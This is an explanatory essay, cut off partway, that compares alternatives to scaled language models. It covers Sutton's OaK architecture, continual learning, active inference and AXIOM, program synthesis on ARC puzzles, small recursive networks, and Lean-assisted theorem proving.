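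According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaZero discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, and kept improving with a larger network, more games and more thinking time. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games, so AlphaZero's success without them suggested that human examples can be a handicap.

Board games suit this method unusually well. AlphaZero had the exact rules, so its search always knew how a move would change the board. It could play tens of millions of games using only computation, and its mistakes harmed nobody. Every game ended with a clear reward, so AlphaZero could train on final results instead of using the temporal difference rule. Playing against itself also gave it an opponent of exactly its own strength. Silver and Sutton accept that systems of this kind never moved beyond closed problems like these to open-ended ones with many ill-defined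 rewards.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton went further and said that no system in the field has learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. There are several, including MuZero, another of Silver's systems, which mastered the same board games and Atari video games by planning with a learned model, and V-JEPA 2, which plans a robot's movements with learned predictions. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, immediately narrowed the claim to systems that plan with abstractions they discovered themselves. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and Sutton's own design is meant to fill that gap.

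### How OaK would build its own skills

The design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill that consists of a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop. The knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of using it. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton said the world is too big for engineers to supply the right concepts in advance, so the agent has to create them as it runs.

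OaK is the eleventh of twelve steps in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, a research programme that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) expected to take five to ten years. Their basic agent has four parts. Perception summarises past experience as a current state, policies choose actions, value functions estimate future reward, and a transition model predicts what an action will lead to. All four learn at every moment, with no special training period. The early steps develop this kind of learning in the simplest settings, and the later ones combine the pieces.

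According to a lecture abstract from MIT CSAIL, an OaK agent would create abstractions in a cycle. It would create a feature, set itself the subproblem of attaining it, learn to solve the subproblem, learn a model of what the solution does, and plan with that model.

In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) demonstrated most of the cycle on a grid of 72 squares, laid out as two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step in a patch of squares between the start and the doorway gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

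Here the feature is being in the doorway. The agent's subproblem is to get there while still counting the ordinary rewards and penalties, with a bonus for stopping in the right place. The value of stopping in state s is

z(s) = V(s) + (w̄ − w)·x(s)

where x(s) is 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere, w is what the doorway currently adds to the estimated value, and w̄ is a higher figure that it might sometimes add. Because the penalties still count, the agent learns a route round the bad patch. It then learns a model of this option, which predicts the reward r(s, o) collected on the way and the chance p(s′|s, o) of ending in each place, discounted for the time taken. Finally it plans by updating its values with

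V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′|s, o)·V(s′) ]

where o can be a single move or a whole option.

The experiment's figures imply that the doorway is 12 moves from the start and 6 from the goal. Once the agent has computed the doorway's value, 0.99⁵ = 0.951, it can multiply this by the option's discount, 0.99¹² = 0.886, to get 0.843, the best possible value of the start. This takes one look-ahead instead of the chain of twelve needed with single moves.

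Planning with this option was much faster than planning with single moves. When the agent instead had a skill for taking the shortest path to the doorway, straight through the bad patch, planning was slower than with no skills, because the planner had to consider an extra possibility in every state and it was seldom a good one. An agent that invents its own skills therefore needs a way to tell which ones are useful.

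The researchers chose the doorway feature in this demonstration themselves, although choosing features is the part that OaK most needs to automate. In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues propose that the agent keep scoring its features, skills and models by how much they help with learning and planning, and replace those that don't help. They also suggest combining skills, as a pianist combines notes in a chord. But they describe perception as perhaps the least understood part of the agent, and expect the last steps of the plan to change a great deal.

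Some later work automates more of the cycle. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) introduces AgentOWL, which learns skills and a model of their effects together. When its existing skills have stabilised but none is good enough for the goal, AgentOWL generates a new subgoal. A person still supplies the final goal. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he and Javed have "a vision and inklings" of how to do all of OaK's steps.

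### Networks that stop being able to learn

OaK also needs a neural network that can keep learning for years, which ordinary networks can't be relied on to do. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a network to tell apart two categories, such as cats and houses, tested it on new pictures, then moved the same network on to another pair. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a falling score would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

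The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple distinctions. The decline appeared with many designs and settings, though its timing varied.

The team found the same decline in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the floor never changed. After 20 million steps, it was failing every time. Most units in its networks had become inactive, and the weights had kept growing.

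Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary gradient descent that also resets a tiny share of the least useful units at each step. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm then protects the unit from another reset for a while so that it has time to become useful. This kept the networks learning in all the team's main tests.

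Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting learning needs a steady supply of randomness. Their results are less clear-cut. A standard penalty on large weights, with no randomness added, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. But for the walking robot on an unchanging floor, the penalty shrank the weights so much that the robot couldn't settle on good behaviour, and adding continual backpropagation worked better.

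Later research has qualified the finding. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found on four benchmarks that networks keep their ability to learn much longer when tasks change gradually than when they change abruptly. This makes the problem less worrying, since much of the world changes gradually. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reported that deep networks without non-linear steps don't lose plasticity. Such networks can represent only simple relationships, so the paper proposed units that use sine and cosine waves to balance plasticity with the ability to represent complex relationships.

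In the most relevant follow-up, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformer language models on eight languages in turn. They used 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of each language and repeated the sequence for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which it had never seen, and measured how fast it learned.

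At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. The largest, with 314 million parameters, improved by more than 1.5% on the team's measure. But every model eventually got worse. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters started to decline only after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. Models also lost plasticity when training mixed the languages throughout, so abrupt changes aren't the only cause.

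Larger models lasted longer, but the gain was less than proportional to their size. Extending that trend to a commercial model is risky, since GPT-3 was more than 500 times as large as the biggest model in the study. The changes were also small, a percent or two over enormous amounts of text. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found several symptoms but no single cause and no remedy. Continual backpropagation is therefore promising but unproven at the scale that matters to Sutton.

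Keeping the ability to learn is also different from remembering what was learned. In one test, Dohare and colleagues kept retraining the network on old categories so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" by regularly creating new units and giving every weight its own step size, so that weights holding established knowledge barely change when a new example arrives. In *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS talk, he says the agent would learn these step sizes as well. The idea is sensible, but Sutton is more confident than the published evidence justifies.

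### What pretraining supplies

Supporters of LLMs can reply that their systems already learn from experience, and learn faster because they don't start from nothing.

In a common version of the reinforcement learning that refines LLMs, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward minus the average. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for each right answer, which becomes more likely, and −0.25 for each wrong one, which becomes less likely. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, much as the agent in the corridor learned nothing until it found the exit.

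Pretraining makes it likely that some of a language model's attempts will succeed. The models in Hernandez-Garcia's study had a vocabulary of 151,680 tokens, so picking ten tokens at random would produce one particular answer about once in 10⁵² tries. Even if a trillion different answers were acceptable, random picking would succeed about once in 10⁴⁰ tries. A model pretrained on a great deal of code may get an easy problem right a quarter of the time, and it can then improve by trial and error.

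Two of Silver and Sutton's own examples of learning from experience started from human data. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from about 100,000 formal proofs created by people before it generated a hundred million more itself. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which they also praise, learned by reinforcement after pretraining on human text. Both examples support learning from experience, but neither shows that an agent should avoid imitating people first.

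Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has since gone much further. Developers use it in training models such as Claude, which helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The groups behind Lean certified the proof as correct. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s*, Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it imitates its training data and can't evaluate its own output. Claude supplied surprising steps in Alpöge's proof five months later, which counts against his argument. Sutton could answer that a model trained against a checker does more than imitate, but then his criticism would no longer apply to the leading models.

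### Sutton's answer

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" warned researchers against relying on human knowledge, but in the interview with Sequoia Capital he didn't object to starting with it, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like. They object that the weights then stop changing, so an assistant that seems to remember its user is only reading stored notes, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

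Sutton's deeper reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so an agent can never store everything it will need and has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. *The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper, makes the idea more precise by treating the agent as part of its own environment, which limits the agent however large it grows.

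This is also why Sutton calls synthetic training data "a big mistake". Any program that generates it is tiny compared with the world. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. If someone wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, an expert would first have to work out what to simulate. The interviewers objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that teams of engineers keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulator.

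Sutton replies that mathematics resembles a board game. The system knows exactly what each step in Lean will do, so it never has to learn how its world works. This reasonably explains why models succeeded early at proofs, and it fits the gap between their strong mathematics and their weaker results on ordinary freelance projects. But it doesn't show that pretrained models can't learn messier tasks with more practice.

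Sutton and Javed's disagreement with the large laboratories is therefore narrower than it sounds. Javed accepts that the coding company Cursor already updates two of its models from what users do. This works because Cursor pools data from many people, which stops any one example from damaging what the model knows. Javed wants a user to be able to teach a personal copy something specific from a single stream of examples, and nobody can yet do that reliably with a large network. He also thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with the new algorithms, because a model has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. That model would still be a neural network trained mainly by gradient descent, so this route is a different approach within deep learning.

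### Where would the reward come from?

A game has a winner and a proof is either valid or not, but most of life has no such clear measure of success. OaK doesn't solve this problem, because the value of the subproblems it creates depends on a main reward that somebody else has to define.

Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of usable signals, such as heart rates, exam results, profits and energy use. They suggest that a neural network could combine these into one reward to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would also adjust the reward according to how satisfied the user said they were. Silver and Sutton cite an earlier paper of theirs, which argued that pursuing even one simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce broad intelligence, because success would require so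 many skills.

This would let an agent find methods that an expert would have rejected, since the user judges only the outcome. But the agent still depends on human judgment, which is weakest where outcomes are hard to recognise. A user can tell whether a cake is good, but may not know for years whether career advice was good. Silver and Sutton admit that there is no guarantee of getting the goals exactly right, which is also a safety problem.

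Delay causes a technical difficulty as well. With γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its full value. In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues propose to drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step instead. The agent learns its average, r̄, and measures each surprise against it:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

Distant rewards then keep their weight, but the agent still needs repetition to learn which of its many actions led to them. AlphaZero could get that repetition by starting another game immediately. But someone learning Spanish takes few exams, and Silver and Sutton themselves note that drug trials can't be completed overnight. An agent that learned only from such events would learn slowly, which is a strong practical reason to give it human knowledge first.

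### What the companies have to show

Much of the public evidence for this route comes from universities and DeepMind, and less from the startups now pursuing it. *Era of Experience* (2026), an article on David Silver's plans for Ineffable Intelligence, explains the company's idea through an essay he wrote with Sutton. That essay predates the company and reports no experiments of its own.

The games programmer John Carmack founded Keen Technologies to build AGI. In a May 2025 talk, he described how its agents learned Atari games on physical equipment, with a camera pointed at the screen and a motor moving the joystick. This is harder than playing in a simulator, because the game doesn't pause while the agent calculates. Sutton joined Keen in 2023, but BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that he and Javed left in July 2026 to start Oak Lab.

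In the long term, Oak Lab wants a trillion-parameter agent to keep learning and planning as events unfold while using only 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since keeping that many parameters in memory would probably take more than that. Sutton argues that computers become about a hundred times more efficient in ten years, so 2,000 watts would be enough today. Both think that is achievable with the right algorithms.

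They hope to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. Javed also expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first, so a weak early result would not count heavily against them. A fairer test would be whether an agent that has worked for months on tasks that keep changing can beat a pretrained model with fixed weights, good notes and the same computing budget.

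## Can explicit models and programs replace trained networks?

The agent that Sutton and Javed plan at Oak Lab would still store its knowledge in the weights of a neural network, where it is hard to read. An older tradition keeps knowledge in a form that people can inspect. Some researchers in this tradition write down a model of how the world produces what a machine senses, with parts such as "object" and "distance", and have the machine fill in the details using probability. Others have the machine search for a short program that fits the evidence. Both groups hope their machines can learn from very few examples, since specifying the kind of answer in advance leaves less to learn.

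### Learning a letter from one example

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum gave the best-known demonstration. Their system modelled a handwritten character as the output of a drawing routine that chooses strokes, joins them and adds the small irregularities of handwriting. Given one picture of an unfamiliar character, it inferred the routines most likely to have drawn it. It then had to find the same character among twenty drawn by another person. It chose wrongly 3.3% of the time, against 4.5% for people and 8% for the best deep network in the comparison. Human judges could barely distinguish the new examples it drew from ones drawn by people.

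The result was impressive, but Lake's team had built in the idea that characters are made of pen strokes, and had trained the system on recordings of people writing 30 other alphabets. Nobody has an equally simple account of how the world produces a photograph of a street.

Dileep George, who now runs Astera's AGI research, tried something more general at the startup Vicarious. His team's recursive cortical network (2017) represents a shape as a hierarchy of contour fragments, with links that keep neighbouring fragments joined when the shape bends. It represents the shape's surface separately. To recognise a letter, the model looks for the arrangement of fragments that best explains the image, including the parts that another letter hides. It solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles, which used distorted text to keep bots off websites. On a test of reading text in photographs, it beat deep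 networks with about 300 times less training data. The team also found that widening the gaps between letters by a quarter, which hardly affects human readers, cut a conventional network's accuracy on the reCAPTCHA puzzles from about 90% to 7%.

Despite its name, the model isn't a neural network in the usual sense. Its advantage came from its assumptions about contours, which matter much less for telling fur from grass. George's model remained a system for shapes, while deep networks kept improving at vision in general as their training data grew.

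### Acting to reduce surprise

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, uses the same kind of explicit model for action as well as perception. The agent holds a model p(o, s), which gives the probability of each observation o together with each hidden state s of the world. It also holds a belief q(s) about which state it is in. In the form that *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* gives, the variational free energy is

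F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ] = KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ] − ln p(o)

The sum runs over all the states. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the correct one, p(s|o). The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is large for observations that are unlikely under the model. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of seeing an elephant in an office. Because KL is never negative, the free energy F is never less than the surprise, and adjusting the belief until F is as low as possible makes it correct.

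An agent could calculate the correct belief directly instead of minimising F, but only in a small world. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* points out that finding the probability of a citrus smell would require summing over every combination of grape, region and winemaking method. Twenty yes-or-no factors already give over a million combinations. Minimising F gives the agent a good approximation without that sum.

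In a minimal example with two states, food is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor, and the agent notices a smell from the left. The smell comes from the left 80% of the time when the food is on the left, and 20% of the time when it is on the right. If o is the agent's observation, then p(o, left) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and p(o, right) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| Belief that the food is on the left | Free energy F |
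|---|---|
| 50% | 0.916 |
| 80% | 0.693 |
| 95% | 0.787 |

F is lowest at a belief of 80%, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1). At that point F equals the surprise, −ln 0.5. A belief of 95% gives a higher F because the agent is more confident than the evidence justifies.

For action, the agent estimates the free energy it expects from each plan. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, write this as

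G = −( expected information gain + expected value of ln p_C(o) )

where p_C is a distribution that gives more probability to the observations the agent prefers. In their example, a maze shaped like a T, a sign shows which arm holds the reward, and an agent that enters an arm can't leave it. They weight a reward at 3, no reward at 2 and a loss at 1. The table below simplifies their example by looking only one move ahead and treating the sign and the reward as certain. It leaves out a constant that is the same for every move.

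| Belief that the reward is on the left | G for reading the sign | G for going left | G for staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.39 | −1.24 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −1.19 | −1.38 | −0.69 |

When the left arm has a 50% chance of being the correct one, the agent reads the sign first, because going left would provide just as much information but might trap it in the wrong arm. At 80%, it goes straight to the left arm, because that choice is more likely to be right and the sign would provide less information. The agent does this without a separate rule for curiosity.

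This also answers an old objection, that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark room. Staying put scores worst here because it teaches the agent nothing and earns nothing. But this reply depends on p_C, which van Oostrum and colleagues assume someone gives the agent. Active inference therefore has the same gap as Sutton's approach, where somebody else has to define the reward.

Friston's followers often tie active inference to a larger claim, the free energy principle, which is supposed to describe how brains and perhaps all living things work. *Forced Friends* disputes that the principle resembles one of the basic laws of physics. Engineers can use the method without settling that dispute. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats active inference as a problem of predicting future sensations and solves it with standard approximations, without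 the principle or the expected free energy G. If that is right, the useful part is a model of the world plus ordinary probability, and it should be judged by how well the systems perform.

### AXIOM's ten games

Until recently, researchers had mostly tried active inference on small problems, building a model by hand for each one. In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025) tried to build one agent that could learn many games from the screen. They worked at VERSES AI, a Vancouver company where Friston was chief scientist.

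AXIOM has four sets of simple statistical parts. The first groups pixels into objects by colour and position. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third contains motion rules of the form "next state = D × current state + b". Each rule has its own fixed numbers D and b and describes one kind of movement, such as a ball in free flight. The fourth learns when each rule applies and when a reward follows, depending on the player's action and the nearest other object.

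AXIOM starts with few parts and adds one whenever no existing part explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames it tries merging similar parts, and keeps a merger if the simplified model predicts at least as well. Merging lets it generalise. For example, if it loses a point each time a ball hits the bottom of the screen in a few places, it can merge those events into one rule covering the whole edge. It uses no gradient descent and doesn't store old frames for retraining.

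The team compared it with two strong deep reinforcement learning systems. BBF learns directly which actions lead to reward, and DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains inside it. Each system played ten simple arcade games of the team's own design for 10,000 steps per game. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs. For the last column, the team set by hand the distance at which two objects affect each other in each game.

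| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, distance set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 |

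AXIOM's lead is large in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. In Hunt, BBF needed 100,000 steps to reach the level AXIOM had reached in 10,000, and DreamerV3 never reached it. Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or outperformed BBF and DreamerV3 in every game, but it averaged lower than both in Cross and Drive, though the results for Cross varied a lot between runs.

The features that make this active inference helped less than one might expect. When the team removed the information gain, the score rose in eight of the ten games, though often by an amount that could be chance. The score rose because a collision is informative the first few times, so an agent rewarded for information gain seeks more of them. The best score in Cross, −7, came from an agent without this reward, which hit a few cars and then stopped trying to cross the road. Removing merging had a much larger effect, lowering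 the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

The most serious objection is that the games closely match AXIOM's own assumptions. VERSES AI describes its benchmark as built on objects, occasional interactions and motion that is roughly linear over short stretches. Every object is a single flat colour, which makes it easy to find. BBF and DreamerV3 began without this knowledge, and the team ran them at lower image resolution, mostly with their published settings. The comparison shows that the right assumptions save a great deal of data, as Monty's built-in geometry did, but it doesn't show what happens when the assumptions are wrong. In early 2024 VERSES AI had announced a harder goal, to match the best systems on the standard Atari games with a tenth of the data. Heins and colleagues leave Atari to future work, and say that it will first require a way to learn the core assumptions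 instead of engineering them.

The saving in computation is also smaller than the saving in data. AXIOM has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3, and it updates its model about seven times as fast as BBF. But it takes 0.25 to 0.5 seconds to plan each move, and a full run takes around half an hour, about as long as BBF's.

AXIOM's readability makes it easier to correct precisely than a trained network. When the team changed every object's colour halfway through, AXIOM treated familiar objects as new ones and its score often dropped. The researchers could tell it to ignore colour when identifying objects, which fixed the problem in games where shape was enough. BBF, a trained network, needed no correction because the new colours barely affected it.

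Outsiders may wait some time for the Atari test. In June 2026 VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was ending its AI operations for lack of capital, and Friston resigned. The code is public, so another group could continue the work. The closure is better evidence about the company's finances than about the method.

### Searching for a program

A program can be an even more compact model than AXIOM's. Take an invented puzzle in the style of the ARC tests, where B is a blue cell and R a red one:

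```
Input        Output
B B .        . . .
. . B        . . B
. . .        . R R
```

The solver has six operations: flip left to right, flip top to bottom, rotate a quarter turn clockwise, drop every coloured cell as far as it will go, paint the bottom row's coloured cells red, and erase the top row. The simplest method, program synthesis by enumeration, tries every program of one operation, then every program of two, and so on until one turns the input into the output. There are 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 programs of up to three operations, and the only one that works is rotate, then drop, then paint. The solver can then run that program on a new grid.

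Having only one example is not a great handicap here, because few short programs fit it by accident. The difficulty is the number of candidates, since even this tiny set of operations gives about 60 million ten-step programs. Johan Sonne Wind's program, which won the first ARC contest in 2020, used 142 versions of hand-written grid operations. These can form about 407 million sequences of four, but the program kept the search manageable and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

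A trained neural network can narrow the search. Suppose it is given the example, in which the cells have turned, sunk and partly changed colour, and it predicts that rotate, drop and paint are the most likely operations. Searching with those three leaves only 39 programs of up to three operations, and 59,049 of length ten. But if the network wrongly leaves out rotate, the search can't succeed however long it runs. Practical systems therefore try unlikely operations later instead of excluding them.

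DreamCoder (Ellis et al., 2021) also learned to improve its set of operations. In its "wake" phase it searched for programs that solved its tasks. In one "sleep" phase it added fragments that its solutions had in common to its library. In another it made up practice problems from the library and trained its neural guide on them. If many grid puzzles needed "rotate, then drop", DreamCoder could make that a single operation. The example would then take two steps, and a search of at most 56 programs would find it. Given basic arithmetic and a few general tools for handling lists, DreamCoder built up vector operations and used them to recover most of a set of 60 laws from physics courses. Starting from a much smaller set of primitives, it took roughly a year of processor time to rediscover some standard programming functions.

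Language models have since become the most effective guide for this kind of search. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved half of a public set on which language models alone had done poorly. The method is essentially the one above, except that the programs can use all of Python and the guide was trained on much of the code on the internet.

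This makes the task harder for François Chollet, who left Google and founded the company Ndea in January 2025 with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of Zapier. Ndea is betting on program synthesis guided by deep learning. Chollet argues that a general intelligence needs both, because gradient descent needs many examples to fit a smooth function, while a search for programs can find an exact rule from two or three. The growing ability of language models to write and test their own code supports his case for combining the two, but it also means that the large laboratories already have such a combination. To contribute something distinctive, Ndea would need a better search, or a way of building up new concepts as DreamCoder did, and it would have to beat a commercial model that writes Python.

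### One graph for everything

Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon has a broader aim. It stores facts, rules and programs in one large graph, called the Atomspace. Programs written in its language, MeTTa, can rewrite the graph, including other programs stored there. Logic, evolutionary search and neural networks are all supposed to work on this same graph, so that one method can start from another's results.

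Probabilistic logic, one of those methods, shows how this would work. Suppose 80% of the animals in a garden are birds and 90% of birds fly. Among all animals in the graph, 20% are birds and 30% fly. Then (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9)/0.8 = 15% of the animals that aren't birds fly, and the system estimates that about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 75% of the garden animals fly. This assumes that garden birds are typical birds. Anyone can check the steps and find the faulty assumption if the answer is wrong.

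The hard part is deciding which facts to combine. A graph with a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them produce nothing useful. Hyperon has a mechanism that spreads "attention" towards the parts of the graph that have recently been useful, but it would have to work extremely well. The 2023 paper on the design describes components and plans but doesn't compare Hyperon with trained networks on a shared test, so it is hard to say whether Hyperon has a scaling problem or just hasn't been scaled up yet.

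Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs starts with a language model and wants to join it to a symbolic procedure. According to Transformer, Cao thinks people reason with a graph of concepts that they keep changing. The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026 and sells its platform as a source of scientific hypotheses and designs for experiments. It says it can go beyond a language model, but its butterfly-wing sheet was a poor showcase because two journalists roughly matched it with Claude. The journalists didn't test their designs, though, so this doesn't show that the symbolic part is useless.

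### Tiny networks that correct themselves

In 2025 two very small neural networks did surprisingly well on the puzzles Chollet had designed to favour programs. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient Intelligence, had 27 million parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, had 7 million, about 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3.

The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers. A two-layer network reads the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad, and updates the scratchpad several times. Then it uses the scratchpad to revise the draft. It repeats this cycle, up to 16 times per puzzle during training, when it also learns from the remaining errors at each stage. In the sudoku version, one stage passes the information through the equivalent of 42 layers, using the weights of two.

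The Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and 40% and 6% when ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vastly larger model, scored 37% and 5%. After training on only 1,000 sudoku puzzles, a two-layer version solved 87% of hard test puzzles and a four-layer version about 80%, presumably because larger networks memorise the examples more easily.

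These results show that the puzzles didn't mainly require size, and that a network can make up for having few parameters by reusing them. They are weaker evidence that scale is unnecessary for intelligence. The Tiny Recursive Model can only solve grid puzzles. It trains on the worked examples from the same puzzles it will be tested on, in up to 1,000 altered copies each, and learns a separate label for every puzzle, so a new puzzle requires more training. The large models solved the puzzles as a by-product of much broader abilities, and have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

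The tiny networks don't support the case for explicit programs either. They learn by gradient descent, and their scratchpads are as hard to read as any other network's. ARC Prize examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that its brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little, and that most of its performance came from repeatedly correcting its answers. Large models can also use this idea, by checking and revising their answers.

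### Why these methods have stayed small

Nearly all of these systems face too many possibilities to search them all. AXIOM looks 32 moves ahead. With three possible actions per move, there are about 1.9 quadrillion sequences of that length, so it samples 512 of them and concentrates on the kinds that do best. That works in an arcade game, where many different plans are good enough, but it would work much less well for a proof or a long computer program, where a single wrong step can invalidate the whole result.

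Someone also has to supply the starting knowledge. According to Transformer, researchers in the 1970s built a tool for diagnosing bacterial infections by turning doctors' expertise into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out anything the doctors couldn't put into words. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, spent decades entering tens of millions of common-sense facts by hand without producing a general intelligence. The newer systems need far less hand-entered knowledge, but a person still chose Lake's strokes, AXIOM's moving objects and Wind's grid operations, each for one kind of problem.

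The two difficulties make each other worse. If a designer supplies few concepts, the machine has to find longer programs, but supplying many gives it more options to search at every step. DreamCoder's growing library was meant to avoid this trade-off, but the computation needed for search limited how much it could learn. A trained network avoids the trade-off because adding knowledge to it doesn't slow down each answer in the same way. This is a good reason to expect explicit methods to work best in combination with large networks.

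### Who deserves the credit for a proof in Lean?

The strongest case for such a partnership is the use of language models with Lean, a proof-checking language. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and the definitions in use. It has no learned weights, and its checks are deterministic. The language model proposes a step or a whole proof and, if Lean rejects it, uses the error messages to try again. The Riemann proof of November 2026 was produced this way.

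The old difficulties of search and acquiring knowledge are both much smaller in formal theorem proving. At any point in a proof there are unlimited possible next steps, including intermediate results nobody has stated before, and the network narrows them to a few worth trying. The knowledge comes largely from Mathlib, a library of more than a million lines of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written over many years. Models can now add to the library themselves, whereas Cyc's staff had no such help.

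Gary Marcus and other critics of pure deep learning count this as a victory for symbolic AI. The network makes mistakes it can't reliably detect, and Lean filters them out. Without Lean, nobody could trust a proof as long as the Riemann one. Lean can also supply the reward in training, so some of the network's skill comes from a symbolic system. On this reading, deep learning's most celebrated achievements came from the kind of hybrid that critics had recommended for decades.

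Advocates of scaling answer that the ideas came from the network. Lean can reject a bad proof but could never have suggested a good one, and mathematicians had used it for years before then without it proving anything famous by itself. The Mathematical Olympiad offers some evidence for this view. In 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems that worked in formal languages. In 2025 both DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, under the same time limit as the students. If a model can do without the checker, the checker looks more like a tool than an essential part of an intelligent system.

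The advocates seem closer to the truth about where the reasoning happens, and the critics about why anyone can rely on the result. A strong model can still find many proofs without Lean, though people would have to check them, which is hopeless for the longest ones, and almost nothing new gets proved without the network. This supports the claim that symbolic tools are worth funding. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, long before language models could use it, and few investors in deep learning would have chosen to fund it then. The same evidence gives much less support to Ndea or Hyperon, which need the symbolic part to do some of the discovering.

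Lean's success also depends on mathematics having complete and agreed rules. Engineers can write similar checkers for some software and computer chips, and language models could make those checkers much easier to use. For a medical diagnosis or a business plan, somebody would first have to write down what counts as correct, which the builders of the 1970s rule systems failed to do.

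## Who pays for the alternatives, and how much?

Few people working on alternatives to scaling have had an employer as patient as Microsoft was with Lean. Most depend on venture investors, who hope to sell their stakes at a profit, and the rest depend on a few philanthropists and government agencies.

The table lists the main sums outside China. The "undecided or mixed" group covers organisations that haven't decided how far to depart from deep learning, or whose work could serve any method.

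| Group | Recipient and main funders | Amount | Date | Duration | Conditions | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
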